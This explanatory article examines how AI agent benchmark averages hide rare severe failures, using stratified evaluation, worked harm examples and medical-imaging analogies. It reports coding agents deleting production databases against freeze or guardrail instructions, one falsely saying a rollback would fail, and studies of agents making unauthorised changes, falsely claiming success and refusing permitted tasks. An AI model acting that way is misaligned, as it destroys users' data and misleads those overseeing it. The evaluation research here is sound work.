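# Why average performance scores for AI agents hide rare, severe failures

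## What does an agent's average score measure, and what counts as a rare severe failure?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, issuing refunds or steering a car, rather than only producing text. Developers and buyers usually rank agents by task success rate, the share of test tasks an agent completes. Each task counts as a pass or a fail, so every failure has the same weight. An agent can therefore rise in the rankings while it keeps failing in a few situations where failure does great harm.

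In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts that the agent nevertheless deleted the production (live) database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. That was wrong, and he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced safeguards, including automatic separation of development and production databases. The agent also generated a widely quoted apology saying it had panicked, but that text is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

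Something very similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leib (2026) relays Crane's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers try out changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the production database was gone in about nine seconds. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The disruption lasted 30 hours, until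 Railway restored the data from its own backups.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side of the PocketOS case in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that opened everything in the account. It then sent one valid request to an older interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours and let the user undo it. With a narrower token or that delay, the same mistake might have wasted only a few minutes. Severity is how much harm a failure does, regardless of how often it happens, and this case shows that it depends on the systems around the agent as well as on the agent's action.

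### How a benchmark run produces the number

A benchmark is a collection of test tasks with a method for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A program called a harness gives the agent its instructions and tools and records its steps. A grader, or checker, then scores the result, often by inspecting the final state of the environment rather than the agent's own account of it. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader looks for the reservation in the database.

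*τ-bench* (2024), for example, tests agents on customer-service work. A second language model plays a customer, following a script that the agent never sees. The agent talks with the customer under a written company policy and uses tools to read or change a database of orders. When the conversation ends, a checker runs two tests. One compares the final database with the single correct version worked out beforehand. The other checks whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Each test yields 0 or 1, and the checker multiplies the two results, so the agent must pass both tests to pass the task.

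The task success rate is the average of these scores. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when the agent passes task *i* and 0 when it fails, then over *N* tasks

success rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

An agent's results vary from run to run, so testers often run each task several times and score it by the fraction of runs passed instead of a single 0 or 1.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The model often refused tasks that bordered on biology or hacking, and Vals AI let two other Claude models step in when it did. The score drops to 79.03% if every task they assisted with counts as a failure. Such a refusal wastes some of the user's time, but pass-or-fail scoring gives it the same zero as a run in which the agent wipes the machine.

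The field settled on the average score for good reasons. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, but they grant that it is simple to compute, easy to compare across systems, and a clear target for developers. Checks written as code are cheap and reproducible, and Anthropic argues that they let a team evaluate a new model in days instead of weeks. Scores have also reflected real improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair reported faults in open-source Python programs, they rose from 40% to over 80% in a year.

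Rabanser and colleagues object that the success rate counts a formatting error and a deleted file equally. The checker in *τ-bench* has this property, because it fails any run whose final database does not match the correct one. An agent that cancels the wrong customer's order scores zero, and so does an agent that never makes a harmless change of address.

### How often, and how bad

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power estimate the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. Evaluators can do the same for the ordinary failures of software agents.

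| | Little harm | Great harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Happens often** | The agent reports a job as done when it is not, and the user notices | The agent refunds the wrong amount on order after order |
| **Happens rarely** | The agent buys some groceries without asking | The agent deletes a production database |

The rows are a rough judgement, since none of these failures has a known rate across all agents in use. False reports of completion seem to be common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined thousands of runs on the successor to τ-bench and found that in some kinds of customer-service work the agent claimed success in 45–48% of the runs it had failed, though in telecom support the figure was 3%. How severe a false report is depends on the job. A user who is told that a backup is done when it never ran may not find out until they need it.

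When Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on customer-service tasks, the most frequent rule violation was wrong charges and refunds. A failure that frequent can do a lot of damage, but an ordinary test will find it. In another real case, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it placed a $31.43 order without asking for confirmation, as it should have. The troublesome cases are the rare severe ones, which are situations that make up a small share of use but in which a failure does great harm.

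Collections of past incidents show how severe agent failures can be. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) uses a five-point scale to rate the severity of coding-agent failures that users reported on GitHub, and it finds data loss in 31.1% of them. In one report, an assistant removed 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 72 of which caused harm in real use. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and 62 of the 72 incidents involved no attacker.

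These collections are nearly useless for estimating how often failures happen. People file reports when something has gone badly wrong, not for the thousands of sessions in which nothing did, so we don't have the total number of sessions needed to calculate a failure rate.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a sample of nearly a million tool calls, the single actions that agents take through software. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, which is a small share but still some 8,000 actions. The 0.8% is not a failure rate, because sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible, and most such emails are presumably fine. The figure also depends on Claude's classifications, and some of the riskier-looking calls were probably tests.

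### The tail and the mix of cases

Suppose someone ranked every session an agent ran in a year by the harm it did. Nearly all of them would have done little or no harm. The tail is the high-harm end of that ranking, where outcomes are rare.

To say anything about the tail, a tester has to sort cases into kinds. A stratum (plural strata) is a defined kind of case, such as "ambiguous request" or "delete command in a live system", whose results the tester reports separately. The deployment mix is the set of proportions in which the different kinds of case occur in real use. Any overall success rate is a weighted average over strata:

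overall rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *p* is the agent's success rate in a stratum and *w* is that stratum's share of the tasks. In real use, the weights come from the mix of tasks the agent is given, while whoever assembles a benchmark sets its weights, often without meaning to.

The two sets of weights can differ widely. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks with 76,155 real sessions of OpenClaw, an agent that developers use to edit files and run commands. The comparison uses total variation distance, the fraction of one collection that would have to change category for its mix to match the other's. The distance from the real sessions was 0.80 for SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, and 0.27 for RealClawBench's own 281 tasks, which were rebuilt from real sessions. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of those 281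 tasks. Besides the plain pass rate, Lv and colleagues define a score reweighted to the deployment mix and use separate scores by category to expose failures on rarer work.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the whole US labour market. Test tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the test tasks they mapped and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues think this is because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to state and verify. The benchmarks' emphasis on code matches current agent use better than it matches employment, since software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

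Matching the mix of tasks to real use makes the average a better estimate of what a typical user will experience, but it does little to help measure rare failures. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 10,000 sessions, a set of 281 tasks drawn in proportion to use will almost certainly not contain it. Lv and colleagues also filter out unsafe sessions before building tasks, which is sensible for a public release but probably removes some of the cases relevant to severe failures.

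### Hard, rare and costly

A harder benchmark would not solve the problem, because a task's difficulty is how likely the agent is to fail it, and that has no fixed connection with how much harm the failure does. GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, sorts its tasks into levels of difficulty, from simple lookups to the coordination of many tools. An agent that fails at the top level has typically given a wrong answer to a test question, which harms no one. Rarity doesn't determine severity either, since many unusual requests, such as converting a file from an obsolete word processor, are harmless.

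The PocketOS task was fairly easy. An engineer who meets a credential mismatch asks for the right credential, and one would expect a strong agent to do the same almost every time. Credential mismatches are common, but it is rare for one to occur when the agent also has access to a token that opens the whole account. That combination is why the mistake did so much damage.

A benchmark that gets harder every year may never include an easy task that goes catastrophically wrong one time in a thousand. Anthropic recommends that capability tests start with a low pass rate, so that developers have something to improve on. Tasks that agents nearly always pass can move to a regression suite, which developers rerun to check that performance hasn't dropped. This is good practice for most purposes, but a task with a rare catastrophic failure looks solved, so developers turn their attention elsewhere.

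### When a better average could go with more harm

An agent that does better on average often does better on severe failures too. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable model from each provider also had the best record of following the rules. So anyone who worries that harm might rise along with the average score needs to explain how that could happen.

The pass mark itself may overlook damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, checking both whether they met the goal and whether they did collateral damage, meaning changes beyond what the user had authorised. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs. In 11.4% of all runs they met it but also did collateral damage, and a check of the goal alone would have counted those runs as successes. Much of this damage came from ambiguous requests. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful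 runs did collateral damage, which is still about one in 25. Training an agent to finish more tasks could raise both its success rate and the damage it does, if part of the gain comes from pushing past obstacles where it used to stop.

A better average score could also lead to more severe failures because people use the agent more. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, newer users let the agent work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not stopped paying attention. Still, if a company gives an agent twice as many jobs because its average score improved, and the chance of a severe failure on each job stays the same, the company should expect twice as many severe failures.

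Which of these happens, and how much it matters, depends on how the agent performs in each stratum, how often that stratum comes up and how much harm a failure there does, none of which can be read from the success rate. The question is when a better average comes with more harm, and how to find out before the harm is done.

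## How does an average make rare severe failures disappear?

The overall success rate weights each group of tasks by its share of the test, so no group can change the total by more than that share. If severe cases make up 1% of the tasks, an agent that fails all of them scores only one percentage point lower than an otherwise identical agent that passes them all. The failing agent can close that gap by improving its success rate on the other 99% of tasks by just over one percentage point.

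### Two agents and 10,000 tasks

Suppose two agents attempt the same 10,000 tasks, of which 9,900 are routine and 100 are rare severe cases, such as a cleanup job on a machine that holds the only copy of a customer database. Agent A succeeds on 95% of each kind. Agent B succeeds on 96% of the routine tasks and 20% of the severe ones. Assume that a failed routine task causes 1 unit of harm and a failed severe task causes 1,000.

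| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks passed, of 9,900 | 9,405 | 9,504 |
| Severe tasks passed, of 100 | 95 | 20 |
| **Success rate** | **95.00%** | **95.24%** |
| Harm from routine failures | 495 × 1 = 495 | 396 × 1 = 396 |
| Harm from severe failures | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 |
| **Total harm** | **5,495** | **80,396** |

B ranks above A even though it does about 15 times the harm. Routine tasks make up 99% of the average and severe tasks 1%, so B's 1-point lead on routine tasks adds 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 points to its score, while its 75-point deficit on severe tasks subtracts only 0.01 × 75 = 0.75. B would still rank above A, with 95.04%, if it failed all 100 severe tasks.

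The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 1,000. B avoids 99 routine failures and adds 75 severe ones, or 1.32 avoided for each one added, so it does more harm as long as a severe failure is more than 1.32 times as bad as a routine one. In general, an agent that trades routine failures for severe ones gets a better score if it avoids more than one routine failure for each severe one it adds. It still does more harm if that number is smaller than the number of times worse a severe failure is than a routine one.

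B's 20% failure rate on severe tasks is more open to doubt. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live software tools, agents used a forbidden destructive tool in only 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available, or 0.9%. Suppose instead that A fails 1% of the severe tasks and B fails 2%, with routine performance as before. B then scores 96.02% to A's 95.04%, but does 2,396 units of harm to A's 1,495. The average still ranks the more harmful agent first, but this result now depends heavily on severity, because B does more harm only if one severe failure is worse than 99 routine ones.

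An evaluator can end up with a misleading score in several ways, and any one of them is enough.

### Scoring every task as pass or fail

A checker that returns only 1 or 0 discards severity before anyone averages the scores. Suppose Agent C fails 500 tasks, as Agent A does, but 80 of C's failures are severe. Both agents score 95.00%, but C does 80,420 units of harm compared with A's 5,495.

Separate scores for routine and severe tasks would reveal the problem with C, but failures within each group can also differ in harm. Suppose A stopped and asked for help on the five severe tasks it failed, and the checker marked this as a failure. Each of those failures would then cause about 1 unit of harm instead of 1,000. A's total harm would drop from 5,495 to 500, but its success rates overall and on severe tasks would stay the same.

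In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should read the logs, which record what an agent did at each step, to recover what the score leaves out. For an event as rare as a deleted database, they advise setting up the search to miss as few cases as possible, since a person can check the handful of matches by hand.

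A score can also fall when little harm has been done. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under the strict marking rules, but only 0.04 points below it under looser rules that forgive formatting differences. A program that needs an exact format may break on answers that fail only the strict rules, but a user reading those answers might hardly notice the failures.

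### Leaving the cases out of the test

If a test set contains only routine tasks, A scores 95%, B scores 96%, and B's weakness on severe tasks doesn't affect the result. A test set can lack severe tasks purely by chance. A random sample of 200 tasks from the mix above contains two severe tasks on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Because B passes some severe tasks, its chance of completing a 200-task test without a severe failure is higher, at about 20%.

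Many benchmarks are around this size. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) lists 16 earlier agent benchmarks with 15 to 2,740 tasks each, and about half have 400 or fewer. Rabanser and colleagues used sets of 165 and 26 tasks. If the builders had drawn those tasks at random from a pool in which 1% of cases were severe, the larger set would have had a 19% chance of containing none, and the smaller set a 77% chance. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, which is a good way to measure consistency, but repetition can't add a kind of situation that the set lacks.

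The same problem affects systems much simpler than agents. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) discusses a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Burnell and colleagues point out that testing it only on light-skinned faces would greatly increase the measured accuracy without making the program any better.

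Sometimes a test includes the right task but leaves out what makes it dangerous, because test environments tend to contain only the records that the task needs. Lia and Dipta took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine apps, and added up to four everyday hazards to each, without changing the goal or the correct result. One hazard is an error message that doesn't show whether an action went through, so an agent that retries a flight booking without checking may buy two tickets. Another is a message from someone the user knows, asking for a change that the user doesn't want.

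Across 16 models, the average pass rate was 69.5% in the clean environments and 31.3% with all the hazards present. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%, and the strongest models generally lost the most points. Real tasks seldom involve every hazard at once, so 31.3% is not an estimate of everyday performance. Still, a developer who saw only the 96.6% score would have had no reason to expect a 40-point drop.

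Lia and Dipta also used a separate grader to check the logs and final databases for seven specific kinds of failure. A run could pass the original check and still contain one of these failures. The same failure can therefore be missed in two ways, because a clean test environment may not trigger it and a pass-or-fail check may not detect it when it occurs.

### Cancelling losses against gains

Now suppose that A and B are the old and new versions of one agent. The developer sees only an improvement of 0.24 percentage points, but at least 99 routine tasks that used to fail now pass, and at least 75 severe tasks that used to pass now fail. The score changes by the difference between these counts, divided by the number of tasks: (99 − 75) / 10,000 = 0.24%.

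Researchers call an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that flip this way. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of items the old version got right. If the 75 severe tasks are the only negative flips between A and B, the rate is 0.75% by the first definition and 0.79% by the second. Both rates look harmless because each is itself an average that counts every item equally. Of the 95 severe tasks that the old version passed, the new version fails 75, or 79%.

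Large gains and losses cancel in practice. Xu and Wu asked three OpenAI models 900 public test questions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from chance. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the IFBench score rose by 1.9 points, while 11.3% of the questions became reliably better and 8.3% became reliably worse. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, the same procedure found no reliable changes.

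Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, found something similar in agents doing office work. They compared agents with and without skills, written procedures that a developer adds to an agent's instructions. Over 18 comparisons, 553 failures turned into passes and 324 passes turned into failures, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. In one set of comparisons, the collection of skills that fixed the fewest tasks came out best overall because it also broke the fewest. On questions about financial documents, 73% of the new failures occurred because the agent used the wrong input, such as the wrong table, even though it had read the input correctly without the skills. Tank and Nama ran each task only once with and once without each collection of skills, so some of the changes are probably noise.

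Neither study sorted its items by severity. Both show that a small net change can conceal many losses, but those losses could be on trivial items or dangerous ones. Severity matters more in a medical comparison that Burnell and colleagues describe. An AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast-cancer screening, but it missed several cancers that all six had caught.

Anyone with the result for each item can look for losses of this kind, but outsiders rarely have those results. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers from leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

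### Averaging safety with other scores

Suppose the evaluator does measure safety, as the share of tasks without a severe failure. A gets 99.95% and B gets 99.20%. Because severe cases are rare, the 75-point gap in the severe stratum shrinks to 0.75 points. If the evaluator averages safety with three other scores into a single grade, the gap adds only 0.19 points to the difference between the two grades. B could make that up by scoring 0.75 points higher than A on any one of the other three.

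An average can make severe failures look much rarer by including runs in which they could not have happened. The 75 destructive actions in *DynamicMCPBench* are 0.9% of the runs in which the agent could have taken one, but 0.14% of all 54,000 runs, because most runs gave the agent no such opportunity.

Rabanser and colleagues avoid the second round of averaging by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the mean of scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They report safety separately, as a hard constraint. They argue that an agent that does catastrophic harm in 1% of cases shouldn't get a high safety score just because the other 99% went well. By the same reasoning, their safety score needs careful interpretation, since it is also an average over tasks.

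Giving every task equal weight treats them all as equally important, even when nobody has thought about the weights. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. A task about understanding sports counts as much toward its overall score as one about cause and effect. They say evaluators seldom explain such choices.

### Averaging harm instead of passes

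Averaging as such isn't the culprit. Take the mean of harm over the same 10,000 tasks, instead of the mean of passes, and A comes to 0.55 units per task and B to 8.04. The agents are now in the right order. Written over strata,

expected harm per task = *w*₁*q*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂*s*₂ + …

where *w* is a stratum's share of real use, *q* is the agent's probability of failing there and *s* is the average severity of those failures. If all three are correct, the sum gives the expected harm correctly, however rare the severe cases are. Almost all of B's harm comes from 1% of its tasks, and the mean includes every unit of it.

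The inputs are hard to estimate accurately, though, and expected harm is far more sensitive to them than the success rate is. If severe cases make up 0.5% of use instead of 1%, B's success rate rises only slightly, from 95.24% to 95.62%, but its expected harm per task falls by about half, from 8.04 to 4.04.

The share of each type of work also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls for its study of real use, which it notes overrepresents work with many steps. A programming job with hundreds of file edits counts hundreds of times, while a job consisting of one payment counts once. If the harm depends on the number of jobs, an evaluator who took the deployment mix from such a sample would give the payment too little weight.

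The mean harm hides the shape of the distribution. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (Faugeras and Pagès, 2021) compares a 10% chance of losing 1,000 with a 50% chance of losing 200. The mean loss is 100 in both cases.

Agents can differ in the same way. Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, Agent D fails 1,000 times, causing 10 units of harm each time, and Agent E fails once, causing 10,000 units. Both average 1 unit of harm per task. Over 1,000 tasks, a customer using D will probably suffer close to 1,000 units of harm, while a customer using E has about a 90% chance of suffering none and a 10% chance of suffering at least 10,000. Conditional value at risk, which is the average harm over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, distinguishes the two agents. Over the worst 1% of tasks, it is 10 for D and 100 for E.

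*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the mean because, when nearly all outcomes are harmless, the expected harm is roughly the probability of the severe outcome times its severity, and this product can be small even if the severity is enormous. That is true, but a small product means the expected harm is small, so the mean is accurate. A large company that runs E on millions of tasks can absorb the occasional loss and may have little reason to prefer D, while a small firm that would go bankrupt after losing 10,000 has a very good reason to. One could reply that the severity figure for the small firm should have included the bankruptcy, in which case the two agents never had equal expected harm for that firm.

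Safety engineers debated this problem long before AI agents existed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. From that list, an analyst can plot the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. D's curve stays at 10% up to a damage of 10 and then drops to zero, while E's stays at 0.01% up to a damage of 10,000.

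Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick as the source for their safety score, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. Kaplan and Garrick objected to this kind of product, although the paper also reports the two factors separately. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes.

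Whole curves are awkward to compare, and a buyer choosing between agents will usually want a shorter summary. As a compromise, Faugeras and Pagès propose two numbers, the size of a representative loss and its probability. These are 10 and 10% for D, and 10,000 and 0.01% for E.

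## What appears when agent results are broken down by kind of case?

Expected harm, conditional value at risk and the two-number summary that Faugeras and Pagès propose all depend on how often an agent fails in each kind of case. Stratified evaluation measures these failure rates, which a single pooled score can't show. The tester divides the cases into strata, samples each separately and reports a result for each. Survey statisticians have long done this because a random sample of a whole country may contain almost nobody from a small group they need to know about.

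### From separate strata to a pooled figure

The tester defines the strata before seeing any results. The definitions have to be precise enough that two people would put the same task in the same stratum. The tester then samples enough tasks from each stratum to measure performance there, even if this makes rare kinds of case a much larger share of the test than of real use.

The success rate for each kind of case needs an interval, the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. An agent that passes 19 of 24 tasks has a success rate of 79%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 91%.

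If someone needs a single figure, the tester puts the measured success rates, written *p̂*, into the weighted average from earlier, with weights taken from real use instead of the test's own mix:

estimated overall rate = *w*₁*p̂*₁ + *w*₂*p̂*₂ + …

This is the stratified estimator. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance in sampling, is the square root of

*w*₁²*p̂*₁(1 − *p̂*₁)/*n*₁ + *w*₂²*p̂*₂(1 − *p̂*₂)/*n*₂ + …

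where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tasks sampled from each stratum.

An average can depend heavily on the mix of cases in the test. In the office tests in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on the 45 ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the other 156. In an office where only 5% of requests were ambiguous, the same two rates would give an average of 0.05 × 38.8 + 0.95 × 8.4 = 9.9%. If half the requests were ambiguous, the average would be 23.6%. Because the 15.2% reflects the test's own mix of tasks, the two separate rates are more useful to an office manager, provided the office's ambiguous requests resemble the ones in the test.

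### Where to spend the test tasks

Suppose a tester can run only 400 tasks to evaluate Agent B from the earlier example, which passes 96% of routine tasks and 20% of severe ones. Severe tasks make up 1% of use, so sampling in proportion to use gives 396 routine tasks and 4 severe ones.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the standard error of the pooled figure. The number of tasks in stratum *h* is

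*n*ₕ = *n* × *w*ₕ*σ*ₕ / (*w*₁*σ*₁ + *w*₂*σ*₂ + …)

where *n* is the total number of tasks and *σ* is the standard deviation of the results within a stratum. For pass-or-fail results, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when the agent passes half the time. The tester therefore takes more tasks from strata that are common in use and from strata where results vary a lot.

| Allocation | Routine tasks | Severe tasks | Standard error, pooled rate | Standard error, severe rate |
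|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 396 | 4 | 1.00 points | 20.0 points |
| Neyman | 392 | 8 | 0.99 points | 14.1 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 1.37 points | 2.8 points |

Neyman allocation doubles the number of severe tasks, but only to eight, because the severe stratum hardly affects the pooled rate. An equal split makes the pooled rate slightly less precise but the severe rate far more precise, which is well worth it for anyone worried about severe failures.

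The allocation changes if the tester wants to estimate expected harm, because *σ* is then the standard deviation of harm. If a severe failure is 1,000 times as bad as a routine one, about 380 of the 400 tasks should be ones where failure would be severe. To use the formula this way, the tester needs a severity figure for each stratum and rough estimates of the failure rates, which a small pilot test can provide.

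Another summary, the worst-group score, is the success rate in the stratum where the agent does worst, so it does not depend on the deployment mix. It is 95% for Agent A and 20% for Agent B, although B has the higher average. Researchers also train models to reduce error in the worst group instead of average error. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, names GroupDRO as the standard method for doing this.

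The worst-group score is useful when nobody knows how often each kind of case occurs, but it ignores severity. If an agent's worst stratum is converting obsolete file formats and it fails half of those tasks, its worst-group score is 50%, whether it deletes a database in 2% of cleanup jobs or in none. The score also covers only the strata that someone has defined.

### Strata that nobody labelled

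The best-known example of a missing stratum comes from radiology. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that detects pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in chest X-rays. The program's AUC on a public test set was 0.87. AUC is the probability that the program scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

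A radiologist reviewed the program's mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on them.

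The program had apparently learned to use the treatment as a sign of the disease. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless, so it did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains unlabelled subsets, and performance differs between them. They argue that the hidden subset will often be the more dangerous one, because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones.

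That isn't always so. In their test on bone X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, and they think this gap is unlikely to matter to patients. The gap is more worrying for a hip-fracture program that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, although the 90.0% is based on 38 cases.

They tried three ways of finding such subsets. An expert can list and label the subsets in advance, which takes a lot of work and misses anything the expert doesn't think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, as happened with the chest drains, but is likely to overlook a dangerous pattern that occurs only a few times. A clustering algorithm can group similar images, and a person can then inspect the groups with high error rates. This worked well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the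 low-error group. On the bone X-rays, the groups hardly differed in the features of interest.

Later methods improve on the clustering. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the DOMINO method. A separate, general-purpose image model converts each image into a list of numbers. The algorithm then groups images with similar numbers and similar predictions from the program under test. It doesn't need the correct diagnoses, so a hospital could also use it on new images that no doctor has labelled yet.

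To check the method, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and trained a program that came to rely on them. The method was given no information about the marks, but it found groups whose accuracy matched that of the true hidden groups. On unaltered chest X-rays, it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had around 90%. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low.

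Accuracy was 5% on one group of skin images. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms rather than missed cancers. Automatic discovery can find a group with many errors, but someone still has to work out what kind of errors they are and how much harm they do.

It's also hard to know what these methods miss, because real data doesn't come with a list of its true hidden groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a likely gap in methods that cluster on a network's own internal features. Training teaches the network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a hospital takes its images, so these methods may miss failures caused by that variation.

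These studies all concern image classifiers, but agents have the same problem. At PocketOS, "credential mismatch" would have been an obvious kind of case to test, but few testers would have thought to separate the mismatches where the agent could also reach a token with access to the whole account.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* gives one of the most detailed breakdowns for software agents. Every task in its benchmark, SABENCH, comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A checker extracts each successful change from the agent's log and flags any that isn't on the list, apart from trivial bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read. Separately, it replays the changes on the original records to check whether the agent met the goal.

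Each task contains one of four traps. In tasks with an ambiguous request, the user might ask the agent to forward an email when two fit the description. Mis-targeting tasks include an item that looks like the right one. In cascade tasks, a change such as moving a meeting can send unwanted messages to other people. Overreach tasks give the agent a chance to do more than it was asked, such as commenting on an internal ticket after answering a customer's complaint.

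| Kind of task | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 15.2% |
| Ambiguous request | 38.8% |
| Overreach | 11.0% |
| Mis-targeting | 7.8% |
| Cascade | 6.5% |

The agents had explicit instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. They still made a change before asking in 10.6% of ambiguous runs when the item in question stood alone, and in 76.1% when it belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or a set of linked tickets. The 38.8% is therefore an average over very different situations, although the 76.1% comes from only eight tasks.

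Over the 2,211 runs, one for each model on each task, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change. Ambiguous tasks raise both this figure and the 89.2% goal rate given earlier. The right response to an ambiguous task is to ask, so there is no goal for the checker to test, and every ambiguous run counts as having met its goal. Ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal but included an unauthorised change. Without them, the goal rate falls to 86.1%, and the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change falls to the 4.1% mentioned earlier.

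DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, so a leaderboard would show them as nearly equal. But DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, a difference of 16.4 points (interval 8.9 to 24.8).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 5.5%, but this may be partly because it asked more questions. It asked a question instead of doing the work on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, more often than any other model. Newer models have since replaced many of the models tested, so these figures are little help in choosing one now.

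SABENCH counts breaches of permission without weighing their harm, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts the same as a confidential email to the wrong person. About half the runs with a breach, or 7.6% of all runs, included a change that people outside the workspace could see. Such runs were still much more common on ambiguous tasks (27.3%) than on the rest (2.0%).

People also disagree about what a user has authorised. Three annotators judged 106 changes without seeing the checker's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the checker in 72 cases.

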